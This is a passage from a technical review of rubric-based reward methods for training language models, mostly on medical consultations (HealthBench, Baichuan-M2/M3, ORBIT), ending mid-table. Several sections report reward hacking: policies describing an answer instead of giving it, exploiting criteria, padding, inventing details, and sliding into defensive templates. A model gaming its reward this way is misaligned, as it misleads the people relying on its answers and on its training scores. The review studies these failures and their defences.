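In a second set of experiments, Gunjal and colleagues tested whether rubrics need to be based on a reference answer or written by a physician. They trained on 3,500 HealthBench conversations that already had physicians' rubrics and tested on 1,000 others, drawn as an ordinary sample rather than from the Hard subset. All three rubric versions used implicit aggregation.

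| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, no guidance | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against the reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Rubric a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9% |

Training the policy simply to imitate the expert answers gave only 20.4%.

Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score by 7.8 points, and giving it a rubric written without one raised it by 8.1, so the two helped about equally. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric version "significantly surpasses" rating against a reference, but its lead in the table is 0.3 points. Writing the rubric from the reference answer added about four more points.

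The model-written rubrics did as well as the physicians', and this result mattered most for later work. They did so even though physicians from the same project had written the criteria for the test, which might have been expected to give the physicians' rubrics a clear advantage. The model-written rubrics' lead of 1.1 points is probably too small to mean anything. In another table, a rubric setup that Gunjal and colleagues describe in the same terms scored 37.2% rather than 35.9%, so gaps of about a point may come from details of the run.

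This finding meant that physicians didn't need to write the criteria, but good answers were still needed. When models wrote rubrics without reference answers, GPT-4o's led to a score of 34.2%, and those from six other setups and models led to scores between 31% and 33%. Even rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to a score of 31.9%.

The weights mattered little. The full rubrics scored 37.2%, as did rubrics without pitfalls, and rubrics without labels scored 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria gave 34.9%, so having more criteria helped even though ranking them didn't. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfalls were too generic to help, because predicting how a particular model will go wrong takes human intuition and expertise.

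### Checklists drawn from failed answers

A rubric writer can look at sample answers to see how they go wrong, rather than guess. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this for 130,000 instructions from real users' chats. For each instruction, they sampled answers of varying quality from four Qwen models and asked a larger one, with 72 billion parameters, to list every way an answer could fail. Each item became a yes/no question with an importance score from 0 to 100.

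Viswanathan and colleagues studied instruction following, such as requests for a Spanish translation or for a paragraph that avoids a certain word. Some requirements are easier to check with code than with a language model. For those items, the 72-billion-parameter model also wrote a small program, and the item's score was the average of the program's result and the judge's. The judge gave scores from 0 to 100 rather than yes or no, and the researchers averaged 25 of them for each item to reduce noise.

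When the judge scored answers to a request to translate "Hello how are you doing?" into Spanish without a checklist, it gave 100 to both a correct translation and a garbled mixture of languages. The program, which checked whether the text was Spanish, made the same mistake. With the checklist, the judge gave the correct translation 95 and the garbled text 0.

Unlike Gunjal and colleagues, Viswanathan and colleagues sampled all the training answers from the policy before training began, two per instruction. They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on some item and trained the policy with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Because the policy never received a reward for new answers during training, it had fewer chances to learn what the judge would accept.

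Training with checklists raised the share of answers meeting every constraint on FollowBench, a test of instructions with several constraints, from 71.4% to 75.3%. Training with the same judge but no checklist lowered it to 70.3%, so the improvement came from the checklist rather than from the larger model used as the judge. Checklists improved the policy on all five benchmarks. Training with Skywork, a leading reward model, produced a much higher score than checklists did on AlpacaEval, which tests general requests (44.8% against 36.2%), but lowered the FollowBench score to 69.5%.

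Looking at failed answers also paid off. Checklists that the model wrote from the instruction alone raised the FollowBench score only to 72.8%.

Results on RewardBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the better of two answers, complicate Gunjal and colleagues' test with deliberately worsened answers. Skywork was right in 89.9% of difficult chat comparisons and the checklist in 80.7%, yet the checklist gave better training on detailed instructions. Guiding a policy is evidently a different skill from picking the better of two finished answers.

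Reward hacking appeared even in this setting. In early runs, the policy sometimes satisfied the checklist by describing the answer it was going to give instead of giving it. Viswanathan and colleagues added one general criterion to every list, with the maximum weight, requiring answers to be direct, on topic and suitable in tone. Scoring all the answers was also slow, taking roughly four days on eight high-end processors. Reducing the 25 scores per item to five cut that time by more than half but made the FollowBench gains less consistent.

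### Rubric Anchors and training in stages

Gunjal and colleagues suggested that a policy might first learn the essential facts and only later qualities such as style, but they didn't test this. In August, *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), from Ant Group, Inclusion AI and Zhejiang University, described training in stages. The group had collected more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, by language models, or by both together. Some rubrics applied to a single prompt, others to a whole dataset or type of task.

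Many of Huang and colleagues' tasks were matters of taste. One rubric describes a "plain narrative" style, with short sentences, concrete details and restrained emotion, and lowers the score if an answer sounds artificial. Such qualities come in degrees, so they used a scale, from 1 to 5 for this rubric, instead of yes or no.

Huang and colleagues trained the model in stages because learning strict instruction following and creative writing together often lowered its overall performance. They called this the seesaw effect and attributed it to conflicting goals. The first stage covered instruction following, with fixed rubrics and checks that a program could run. The second covered creative and social tasks, with criteria written for each prompt. Before each stage, they had the starting model answer the candidate prompts and kept those with middling scores. The model had little left to learn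 from prompts with very high scores, and those with very low scores were often of poor quality.

Their aggregation also went beyond a weighted sum. Three of the changes would be useful in medicine too:

- A veto cancels the whole reward if the answer fails a critical criterion. In the bicarbonate example, a veto on the dose would have taken the dangerous reply from 0.45 to 0.
- Saturation makes further points on one quality worth less and less, so that the policy gains more by improving where it is weak.
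- Stretching the top of the scale separates good answers that would otherwise get nearly equal rewards.

Huang and colleagues also used the veto to defend against gaming. In early runs, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, and the reward jumped without any real improvement. The researchers went through the answers with suspiciously high rewards, sorted the tricks into recurring patterns, and wrote a separate rubric to detect them. An answer that used one of these tricks could then lose its entire reward. They report that training became more stable and could continue for longer. However, the defence only covers tricks that somebody has already found, and the policy can learn new ones during training.

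After training on about 5,000 prompts, Rubicon-preview's average on seven benchmarks rose from 65.3 to 70.5. DeepSeek-V3, which is more than twenty times as large, averaged 68.1. Over a third of Rubicon-preview's gain came from one benchmark, Judgemark, where its score rose by 13 points. The average gain on the other six was 3.9 points.

Training in two stages didn't fully preserve what the model had learned in the first. Rubicon-preview's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 83.6 to 81.7, although it improved on two other instruction-following tests. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) later found a similar pattern in an outside test, with gains on open-ended requests and losses on IFEval and the related IFBench. Huang and colleagues call the two stages a pragmatic fix rather than a definitive solution,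 and neither comparison shows how the model would have done if it had been trained on all the same data at once.

### Equal totals and unequal answers

Despite these alternatives, the weighted sum became the norm. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls it the standard formulation and cites Gunjal and colleagues, even though they got better results from a single overall rating. According to *EvoRS* (2026), researchers have since made the criteria more adaptive but still combine them in largely the same way.

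As the fever example showed, a fixed sum can give two answers the same total for very different reasons. *Open Rubric System* (2026) argues more broadly that scoring each answer on its own limits how finely answers can be distinguished during training and leaves the reward open to gaming. It proposes comparing answers in pairs instead.

*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of British Columbia, 2026) keeps one score per answer but calculates it differently. Item response theory comes from educational testing. It treats a student's exam answers as evidence of an underlying ability, and accounts for the fact that some questions are harder than others and some reveal more about that ability. The paper treats a rollout as the student and each criterion as a question.

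Each criterion $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$. The probability that an answer of quality $z$ meets it is

$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z-b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. An answer whose quality equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The larger $a_j$ is, the more sharply the chance rises with quality, so a criterion that good and bad answers meet about equally often has a small $a_j$ and has little influence.

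The judge still gives its yes/no verdicts. The reward is then the quality that best explains all of them together:

$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \left[\sum_{j\,\text{met}} \log P_j(z) + \sum_{j\,\text{not met}} \log\big(1-P_j(z)\big) - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma^2}\right]$$

The last term keeps the estimate finite when an answer meets every criterion, and $\sigma$ controls how far the estimate can move from zero.

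Take three criteria of equal weight, an easy one ($b=-1$), a medium one ($b=0$) and a hard one ($b=1$), and set $\sigma$ and every $a_j$ to 1.

| Criteria the answer meets | Weighted sum | Inferred quality |
|---|---|---|
| Only the easy one | 0.33 | −0.34 |
| Only the hard one | 0.33 | −0.25 |
| Medium and hard | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Easy and medium | 0.67 | 0.34 |

The weighted sum can't reflect that meeting the hard criterion matters more among weak answers, while missing the easy one is the more serious failure among strong answers.

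Yazdani and colleagues prove that a criterion's difficulty can reverse the ranking of two answers. If one answer meets two medium criteria and another meets only a third medium criterion, the first answer wins when all three are equally difficult, but the second wins once the third criterion is difficult enough. With the settings in the table, its difficulty would have to be almost 4, and an average answer would meet such a criterion less than once in 10,000 attempts. The method will therefore break ties far more often than it ranks one rarely met criterion above two ordinary ones. An answer that meets every criterion another answer meets, plus at least one more, always scores higher.

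Using $\Phi$ lets the difficulty of the criteria affect the ranking. With the more common logistic curve, the ranking would depend only on the sum of the $a_j$ for the criteria met. When Yazdani and colleagues set every $a_j$ to 1, $\Phi$ separated 83% of the pairs of medical answers that met equal numbers of criteria and 39% of such pairs in science, while the logistic curve separated none.

New prompts come with new criteria whose difficulty has not been measured, so a separate network predicts $a_j$ and $b_j$ from the text of the prompt and the criterion. At every training step, the method estimates the quality of the new rollouts, then adjusts the network so that its predictions fit the verdicts better. This keeps the estimates current as the policy improves.

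Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of prompts, including Gunjal and colleagues' science questions, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. On hard and very hard criteria in the medical and general science sets, its success rate was 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than that of a policy trained on weighted sums. Across all criteria and all four sets, the advantage was 1.7 points. It disappeared with other policies, at −0.2 points for the smaller Qwen3.5-2B and +0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. Each result comes from a single training run, and the reported margins of error don't cover differences between runs, so the gain for Qwen3.5-4B is weak evidence until it is repeated.

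The formula for $\hat z$ also omits the criteria's weights, which is a reason for caution that better statistics wouldn't remove. A physician may have given an emergency referral ten points and a polite closing one, but the reward distinguishes them only by how difficult they are and how well they separate answers. This makes sense if all the criteria measure a single underlying quality, as Yazdani and colleagues assume, but less sense for an answer that is well written, thorough and unsafe. In their tests, the shared quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria, and scores that did use the weights also rose by 1.7 points for Qwen3.5-4B. Ignoring the weights therefore did no visible harm on average, though an average gives little information about rare dangerous answers.

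The same estimates can reduce the amount of judging. A criterion that every rollout will almost certainly meet, or almost certainly miss, isn't worth checking. Yazdani and colleagues had the judge check the most informative criterion first, updated the quality estimates, and then chose the next criterion. When the judge checked only half of the criteria, the policy scored within 0.1 points of one trained on weighted sums of all the criteria. The judge's work on the medical and general science sets fell by almost half, and each training step took about a quarter less time.

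## Simulated patients, self-grading and reusable criteria in medical training, from August 2025

Gunjal and colleagues had a model write rubrics from reference answers. Three other groups found different ways to get more use from limited expert work. Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, trained a model to write criteria for each consultation. Researchers at Ant Group reused HealthBench's rubrics and had the policy grade its own responses. Optum AI, part of an American health-services company, condensed thousands of HealthBench criteria into 29 reusable ones.

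### A simulated patient and a criteria generator

In *Baichuan-M2*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) wanted their model to practise consultations, in which the doctor has to draw information out of the patient. A language model plays the patient from a script. The script's medical part, taken from de-identified records, covers the complaint and its history. Its psychological part adds a personality and a social background, so an introvert waits to be told things and a patient short of money resists expensive treatment.

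Small models playing the patients volunteered details the doctor hadn't asked for, contradicted the patient's record, or ended the conversation at the wrong moment. Large models did better but cost too much to run during training. Baichuan therefore divided the work among three components. One writes the patient's reply in character, another checks it against the record, and the third decides whether the consultation is over.

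To build the criteria generator, medical experts named the qualities to assess, such as diagnostic accuracy and empathy, and a language model drafted candidate criteria. Baichuan's clinicians chose the criteria that suited each case and gave them weights from −10 to 10. Language models expanded these examples into a larger dataset, which Baichuan used to train the generator. The clinicians therefore worked on these examples rather than on every training prompt, though the description of this process doesn't include their hours.

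On 100 test cases, the generator's criteria matched the clinicians' choices 92.7% of the time. GPT-4.1 judged the matches, counting two criteria as a match if they assessed the same quality. For the six-week-old baby, "urges assessment today" could match "advises a doctor's visit if the fever lasts" because both concern safety advice, although only the first is right. The result shows that the generator covers the right topics, but its criteria could still be medically wrong.

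M2, which has 32 billion parameters, went through three stages of reinforcement learning. The first used questions with checkable answers in mathematics, programming and medicine. The second used open medical questions, for which the generator wrote the criteria and a language model judged the answers. In the third, M2 played a doctor talking to simulated patients, and the generator wrote the reward criteria for M2's next reply based on the conversation so far. M2 trained on short fragments of these conversations, which kept errors from accumulating but gave it little practice in planning a whole consultation.

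The judge often misapplied negative criteria, which describe bad behaviour. It graded whether the answer was good instead of whether it matched the description. Baichuan solved this by writing separate instructions for positive and negative criteria.

The rubric reward also encouraged answers that covered everything, so Baichuan added a bonus for brevity:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \frac{4}{\sqrt{|o|}}$$

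where $|o|$ is the answer's length in tokens. The bonus is 0.10 for an answer of 1,600 tokens and 0.20 for one of 400. Since the rubric reward runs from 0 to 1, cutting three quarters of the answer is worth as much as a tenth of the rubric. An answer receives the bonus only if its group scores well and it does well within the group. How well is unclear, because the text of *Baichuan-M2* puts the bar at the 80th percentile and the formula puts it at the 20th. In Baichuan's test, answers became shorter while their scores kept rising.

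M2 scored 34.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Hard, behind GPT-5 at 46.2 but ahead of every other model Baichuan compared it with. Before reinforcement learning, Baichuan had trained M2 on medical texts and fine-tuned it on two million example answers, so the result doesn't show how much the simulated patients or the generated criteria contributed.

Baichuan also had medical experts compare M2 with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B on 57 difficult cases from Chinese hospitals. The experts preferred M2 in 67% of comparisons on communication, 43% on diagnosis and 34% on safety. They still preferred M2 more often than gpt-oss-120B on safety, but its lead was smallest on treatment and safety, which matter more clinically.

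### What M3 changed

Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Baichuan-M3* that M2's method was highly susceptible to reward hacking. The policy padded its answers, fell back on defensive templates and invented details. The researchers blame the criteria, which were predictable because they depended only on the question.

M3 keeps a core set of such criteria and adds others based on the policy's own answers. A language model searches high-scoring answers for hidden faults and drafts criteria against them, which human experts check. A new criterion is used in training only if many answers violate it, and it is dropped once almost none do. Huang and colleagues had also written criteria against known tricks, but M3 keeps looking for new ones.

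M3's training also checks facts. One model splits an answer into separate claims, and another searches medical sources for evidence. The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda(R_{\text{task}})\,R_{\text{fact}}$$

where $R_{\text{task}}$ is the rubric reward and $R_{\text{fact}}$ runs from 0 down to −1 as the share of refuted or uncertain claims grows. The multiplier $\lambda$ is close to 0 when the rubric reward is below 0.75 and close to 1 when it is above 0.95. This lets the policy learn to give full answers before the penalty makes it cautious.

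The multiplier can rank a worse answer above a better one. An answer with a rubric reward of 0.75 and half its claims wrong keeps almost all of its reward, while one with a reward of 0.95 and a quarter of its claims wrong drops to about 0.70. This should be rare in a well-trained model, since only about 8% of M3's claims were refuted or uncertain even without this penalty.

| Model | HealthBench | Claims refuted | Claims uncertain |
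|---|---|---|---|
| M2 | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% |
| M3 without fact training | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |

Fact training roughly halved the doubtful claims but lowered the HealthBench score by 1.1 points, so choosing by HealthBench alone would have favored the version with more doubtful claims. But Baichuan measured these claims with a stricter version of the checker it had used in training, so the true improvement may be smaller.

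M3's simulated patients mostly just answer the doctor's questions, because M2's more talkative ones had disrupted consultations and made them hard to reproduce. A quarter of the training consultations start partway through, after the patient has interrupted with a question.

Baichuan also stopped giving every turn of a consultation the same advantage. For turn $j$, the advantage is

$$A_j = \frac{\gamma_j R - \mu}{\sigma}$$

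where $R$ is the reward for the whole consultation, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma_j$ is 1 unless the turn contains a fault. Suppose a consultation earns 0.8 in a group with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Its faultless turns get an advantage of +1. If the doctor repeats a question and $\gamma_j$ is 0.1, that turn gets −2.6, so training discourages the repetition even though the consultation went well.

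M3 scored 44.4 on Hard, against 42.0 for GPT-5.2. M3 has 235 billion parameters, more than seven times as many as M2, so the ten-point gain over M2 can't be attributed to the new rewards alone. *Baichuan-M3* calls the result state of the art, but GPT-5 had scored higher in Baichuan's earlier comparison, and a much smaller model from Ant Group had also scored higher.

### A policy that grades its own answers

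That model was Qwen3-32B. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained it on the 4,000 HealthBench conversations outside the Hard subset in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*. They used the physicians' rubrics unchanged, so the method required no new expert time. The policy wrote four answers to each prompt, and its latest version then judged them one criterion at a time. Each conversation had 11 criteria on average, which meant an average of 44 verdicts per prompt. Ye and colleagues clipped negative rewards to zero.

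The main reason for self-grading was to save computing power. With a separate judge, grading took more than half of each training step and occupied 32 extra processors. Self-grading needed no extra processors and shortened the steps by 25% to 35%.

A policy that grades itself may reward its own mistakes, especially as weaker judges tend to score generously. Before training, Qwen3-32B scored its own answers on Hard at 28.8 on average, while GPT-4.1 scored the same model at 14.7. Ye and colleagues therefore used GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training rewards, for the final comparison.

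| Model | Score on Hard, judged by GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 14.7 |
| Trained with a fixed copy of itself as judge | 44.6 |
| Trained with self-grading, judge's temperature 0.6 | 48.6 |
| Trained with self-grading, judge's temperature 1.0 | 50.0 |

The gains remained when the outside judge did the grading. About 30 of the 35 points came from training on the physicians' criteria with a fixed judge, and self-grading added four or five more. The two self-graded runs differ only in temperature, which controls how random the judge's sampling is, and their scores are 1.4 points apart. The gain from self-grading is larger than that difference, but it is based on very few runs.

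The evidence that training also produced a better judge is weaker. On HealthBench's check against physicians, training with the fixed judge raised Qwen3-32B's macro F1 from 0.670 to 0.675, but changing the temperature alone had moved the untrained model's score between 0.668 and 0.671. In the self-graded run, judging improved in most themes as the answers grew longer, which Ye and colleagues call a virtuous cycle. But when they added 1,000 of GPT-4.1's verdicts to the training data to improve judging directly, Qwen3-32B did worse on Hard. The check also uses a fixed set of answers that physicians had already graded, so it can't show whether the policy had lost the ability to detect faults in its own answers.

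GPT-4.1's grades also can't show whether the answers are better for patients, because the criteria for both the grading and the reward came from the same physicians. One French-speaking user asked whether a tetanus booster could wait. The untrained model gave a fairly short answer and lost six points for stating a rule about injuries without saying where it applied. The trained model wrote 15 numbered sections and asked for the user's country in its last sentence. It earned all eight available points, partly for that question. Across the test, completeness and context awareness improved, but communication quality fell as answers grew longer.

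Imitation worked far worse than reinforcement learning. When Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B to copy HealthBench's ideal answers, its score on HealthBench Hard fell from 19.9 to nearly zero, with another model as judge and step-by-step reasoning switched off. Training on 4,000 synthetic conversations with their own rubrics helped, but less than training on the physicians' data.

### Twenty-nine criteria for every conversation

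Many of the physicians' criteria express the same idea in different settings. One might require a summary to keep a patient's details accurate, and another might forbid inventing laboratory results. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) aimed to replace each such group with one general criterion. They started from HealthBench's health data tasks, such as writing clinical notes, because leading models did worst on them.

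Software turned each criterion into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped criteria with similar numbers. Experts then adjusted the groups, removed outliers and settled on 29 general criteria. Two experts checked 500 of the roughly 5,000 group assignments and found 95% correct. The checking took several weeks, compared with the 11 months over which 262 physicians contributed to HealthBench. The time saved comes from reusing those physicians' work, on which the 29 criteria depend.

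Most criteria are irrelevant to any given prompt. For example, a rule about the format of clinical notes doesn't matter when a parent asks about a fever. A language model therefore rates each criterion's relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps those above a fixed threshold, on average 11.5 of the 29. The reward adds one point for each desirable behaviour and subtracts one for each undesirable one, then divides by the number of selected criteria. All the criteria count equally, so missing an emergency lowers the reward no more than poor formatting does.

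Yang and colleagues tested several rewards on health data tasks, with GPT-4.1 grading the answers by the physicians' original criteria. For the small model Qwen3-8B, the scores were:

| Criteria used | Score |
|---|---|
| All 29 reusable criteria | 5.1 |
| One general instruction to follow the user's request | 27.8 |
| Criteria GPT-4.1 wrote for each prompt | 32.1 |
| Reusable criteria selected for each prompt | 34.5 |

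Selecting the criteria made the difference between the worst result and the best. Yang and colleagues describe the selected criteria as competitive with the physicians' own rubrics when used as a reward. However, they also put the criteria in the prompt during training, so some of the gain may come from the prompt rather than the reward.

The test may also have been slightly too easy, because the criteria for the test conversations probably helped shape the 29 reusable criteria. The health data set has 477 conversations with about 10.5 criteria each, or roughly 5,000 in total, which is about the number of assignments in the grouping. CSEDB, a Chinese medical test, doesn't have this problem, and the reusable criteria gave the best results on it for both sizes of model.

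The trained model's answers averaged 364 tokens, down from 683 before training. One of the 29 criteria penalises verbosity. When a user asked for a tidy note about a child's ear infection, the original model added eardrum findings that nobody had reported, while the trained model organised only the facts it had been given.

The criteria also helped models that hadn't been trained on them. When Yang and colleagues added the selected criteria to GPT-5's prompt, its context awareness score rose from 22.5 to 49.7 and its communication score from 54.2 to 65.2. Accuracy rose by only 4.2 points and completeness by 2.0. This makes sense because criteria in the prompt can lead GPT-5 to request missing information but can't supply medical facts it lacks. The results were almost the same with OpenAI's o3 as the judge.

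### Reusable against prompt-specific criteria

| | Who wrote the criteria | Judge in training | New expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Baichuan-M2* | A generator trained on examples that clinicians chose and weighted | A language model | Choosing and weighting the examples |
| Ye and colleagues | HealthBench's physicians, for each conversation | The policy itself | None |
| Yang and colleagues | HealthBench's physicians, condensed into 29 | A language model | Several weeks of checking by two experts |

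The scores don't show which kind of criteria is better, because the two studies used different amounts of computing and data. Qwen3-32B reached 50.0 on Hard with the physicians' prompt-specific rubrics and 19.6 with the selected reusable criteria. Yang and colleagues used about 30 processor-hours for all their training and evaluation, while Ye and colleagues' published step times imply roughly 3,500 for one self-graded run. Ye and colleagues also had more than eight times as many conversations.

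The comparison within *Health-SCORE* is fairer, and reusable criteria do better in it only when they are selected to suit the prompt. After selection, each conversation has about as many criteria as the physicians had written for it.

Reusable criteria are also less specific about the medicine. One of the 29 is that an answer "recognizes critical and life-threatening conditions", and as with the earlier general principles, the judge has to know which conditions those are. General wording works best for behaviour that looks much the same in every case, such as not inventing facts or asking for missing details. Doses, diagnoses and referrals need either prompt-specific criteria or a judge with good medical knowledge. A generator like Baichuan's or ORBIT, the method Wang and colleagues published in October 2025, can produce prompt-specific criteria without a physician for each prompt, but any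 medical mistakes in those criteria become part of the reward.

M3's history suggests that even prompt-specific criteria can become predictable. A policy graded against the same 29 sentences throughout training can probably exploit them even more easily. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that short answers can still rely on stock phrases and needless disclaimers.

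## ORBIT: staged medical training on generated criteria, October 2025 to 2026

A laboratory without a trained criteria generator like Baichuan's can show an ordinary language model some physicians' rubrics and ask it to write a new rubric for each consultation. Wang and colleagues built ORBIT on this idea. They posted the paper in October 2025, and it appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on a single machine with eight graphics processors.

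### From a consultation to a rubric

The prompts came from public collections of Chinese medical consultations. Wang and colleagues cut each conversation off before one of the doctor's replies and had the policy write that reply, without using the doctor's original words as a reference answer. The main set had 2,082 dialogues, many of them about digestive and breathing complaints. A second set of about 8,000 added skin problems, children's illnesses, mental health and chronic disease, and a third contributed about 20,000 more.

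None of these dialogues came with criteria, so Wang and colleagues took examples from HealthBench. They kept the Hard subset for testing and used the other 4,000 conversations, the same ones on which Ye and colleagues had trained their policy directly. For each new dialogue $q$, a language model turns the text into a list of numbers, $\mathbf e_q$, and a search compares it with the list $\mathbf e_i$ for each HealthBench conversation:

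$$\cos(\mathbf e_q,\mathbf e_i)=\frac{\mathbf e_q\cdot\mathbf e_i}{\|\mathbf e_q\|\,\|\mathbf e_i\|}$$

The result is close to 1 when two texts have similar meanings. The search finds ten similar conversations and keeps the three closest, with their full rubrics. It also finds 50 individual criteria, and another model picks the 15 most relevant.

DeepSeek-R1 receives the dialogue and all these examples and writes the new rubric. It is instructed to adapt the examples rather than copy them, and to write 5 to 25 criteria with weights from −10 to 10. Weights of −8 and below are for errors that could kill the patient, such as the wrong medication, and weights of +8 and above are mostly for actions that could save a life. The rubrics averaged 12 criteria.

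The instructions also require each negative criterion to describe a mistake that a judge can see in the answer, such as "Provides false reassurance about a potentially serious symptom", and tell DeepSeek-R1 to avoid phrases like "Fails to" and "Does not". This should prevent the confusion over negative wording that affected Baichuan's judge, but it also makes omissions harder to penalise. Under ORBIT's rule, the answer in the haemophilia case would have missed the bonus for calling for help but not received the ten-point penalty.

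### Filtering by pass rate

Some of the new criteria are too easy to teach the policy anything. To find them, Wang and colleagues had the untrained policy answer each dialogue eight times, and a larger Qwen model with 30 billion parameters judged the answers. The pass rate of criterion $r$ for dialogue $q$ is

$$P(r,q)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_r(q,o_i)$$

where $n$ is 8 and $z_r(q,o_i)$ is 1 if answer $o_i$ meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The average score of a dialogue is

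$$\bar s_q=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(q,o_i)$$

where $s(q,o_i)$ is how fully the answer satisfies the whole rubric, from 0 to 1. One filter drops a criterion if $P(r,q)$ reaches a cutoff. The other drops a whole dialogue if $\bar s_q$ falls outside a chosen range.

For about 40% of the 25,020 criteria, the untrained policy's pass rate was a quarter or less, and for about 42% it was above three quarters. Only about 17% fell in between, where a group of eight answers is very likely to contain both successes and failures.

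In the fever example, suppose the untrained policy urges assessment in two of eight answers, asks about feeding in six, explains the thermometer in seven, and advises waiting at home in one. A cutoff of 0.75 removes the criteria on feeding and the thermometer. Answers A and B now earn 8 points each, C earns 0, and D earns −8. B's advantage rises from +0.16 to +0.90 and C's falls from +0.16 to −0.30, so training now favors the answer that sends the baby to a doctor over the one that doesn't. But A no longer earns points for asking about feeding, so the policy could stop asking without losing any reward.

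The filter's effect on a negative criterion depends on what counts as passing. If an answer passes by making the mistake, the criterion about waiting at home has a pass rate of one in eight, and the filter keeps it. In a later analysis, though, Wang and colleagues count a negative criterion as satisfied when an answer avoids the mistake. Counted that way, its pass rate would be seven in eight, the filter would remove the penalty, and D would score the same as C. A mistake that is rare before training could then become common without being penalized.

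Wang and colleagues tested both filters on the main set. They graded the HealthBench-Hard answers with gpt-oss-120B, as in most of their smaller tests, because GPT-4.1 was expensive. The untrained policy scored 7.2.

| Data used in training | Amount left | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2,082 dialogues, 25,020 criteria | 20.2 |
| Criteria with pass rates up to 0.75 | 14,411 criteria | 19.9 |
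| Criteria with pass rates up to 0.50 | 12,352 criteria | 17.9 |
| Criteria with pass rates up to 0.25 | 10,055 criteria | 18.7 |
| Dialogues with average scores up to 0.75 | 1,403 dialogues | 19.7 |
| Dialogues with average scores up to 0.50 | 701 dialogues | 14.5 |

All three runs with filtered criteria scored lower than the unfiltered one, although Wang and colleagues write that filtering criteria "consistently provides performance improvements". Dropping the easiest 42% of criteria did leave the judge with far fewer to check, and it lowered the score by only 0.3 points, which is too small a difference to be meaningful.

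The unfiltered run also had more steps, 320 compared with 220 or 110 for the filtered ones, so that each run passed through its data equally often. These lengths fit the smaller sets of dialogues, but the runs with filtered criteria kept all their dialogues, so it is unclear whether they were shorter too. Elsewhere, the paper lists the same unfiltered score of 20.2 for a run of 500 steps. Part of the loss from filtering may therefore come from less training, but a longer run might also have widened the gap.

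Another argument for the filter is that the 0.25 cutoff raised the average gap between the highest and lowest rewards from 2.23 to 4.30. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the remaining rewards carry more information. But doubling every gap does not change GRPO's advantages, so a wider range helps only if fewer groups have identical rewards throughout.

Very strict filtering made training fail. When Wang and colleagues kept only dialogues with average scores up to 0.25 and criteria with pass rates below 0.10, 9% of the data remained. The policy scored close to zero on nearly everything, so 35% to 40% of the groups had no spread in their rewards. The reward stopped rising, and the policy settled on short, defensive answers.

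### Restarting at a higher temperature

The reward was the plain signed sum of weights. Each training step used 100 dialogues with eight rollouts each, which required about 9,600 verdicts at 12 criteria per rubric. The judge, the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, ran on four of the eight processors. Wang and colleagues discarded any group whose rollouts all earned the same reward, then sampled more dialogues until the step had 100. They also omitted the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, so the reward included no term to preserve the policy's earlier way of writing.

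As training continues, the policy's answers to a given dialogue become more alike. Entropy, which measures this, is high when the policy has many plausible next words and low when it nearly always picks the same one. In the run on 2,082 dialogues, entropy fell from about 0.66 to its lowest point near step 260. When the answers are similar, GRPO has little to compare, and the policy rarely produces an answer that could get a higher reward.

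At that point, Wang and colleagues restart training from a saved copy of the policy and raise the sampling temperature $T$ by 10%. Their scheme is to start each stage from the best model so far, though in describing the runs they say that training resumed from the latest copy. If the policy gives word $i$ a raw score $\ell_i$, the probability of choosing that word is

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(\ell_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j/T)}$$

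Suppose only two words are possible, and one has a 10% chance at $T=1$. Its chance rises to about 12% at $T=1.1$ and about 14% at $T=1.2$, the highest temperature the scheme allows. The change is small for a single word, but over an answer of several hundred words it makes the rollouts noticeably more varied.

These restarts are the incremental part of ORBIT. The criteria don't become harder from one stage to the next, and the abstract's phrase "dynamically generated" means only that each dialogue gets its own rubric. The method allows filtering again with the current policy's pass rates, but the filtering experiment used the untrained model's. Huang and colleagues had also trained in stages, but to teach different skills in turn, while ORBIT keeps the same reward across stages and makes the sampling more varied.

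On the set of 8,000 dialogues, restarting raised the HealthBench-Hard score from 25.9 to 27.3, again with gpt-oss-120B as the judge. A restart also adds training steps, and Wang and colleagues report no run that continued for equally long at the old temperature, so the gain of 1.4 points may come partly or entirely from the extra training. The gain is probably more than grading noise, because when GPT-4.1 graded another ORBIT model three times, the scores ranged only from 26.8 to 27.7. Scores could vary more between training runs than between gradings.

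### Scores on HealthBench-Hard

Wang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge for the main results, following OpenAI's procedure. They also trained one model on each dataset size for 500 steps and graded these models with gpt-oss-120B.

| Training dialogues | Main result, GPT-4.1 as judge | Single run, gpt-oss-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|
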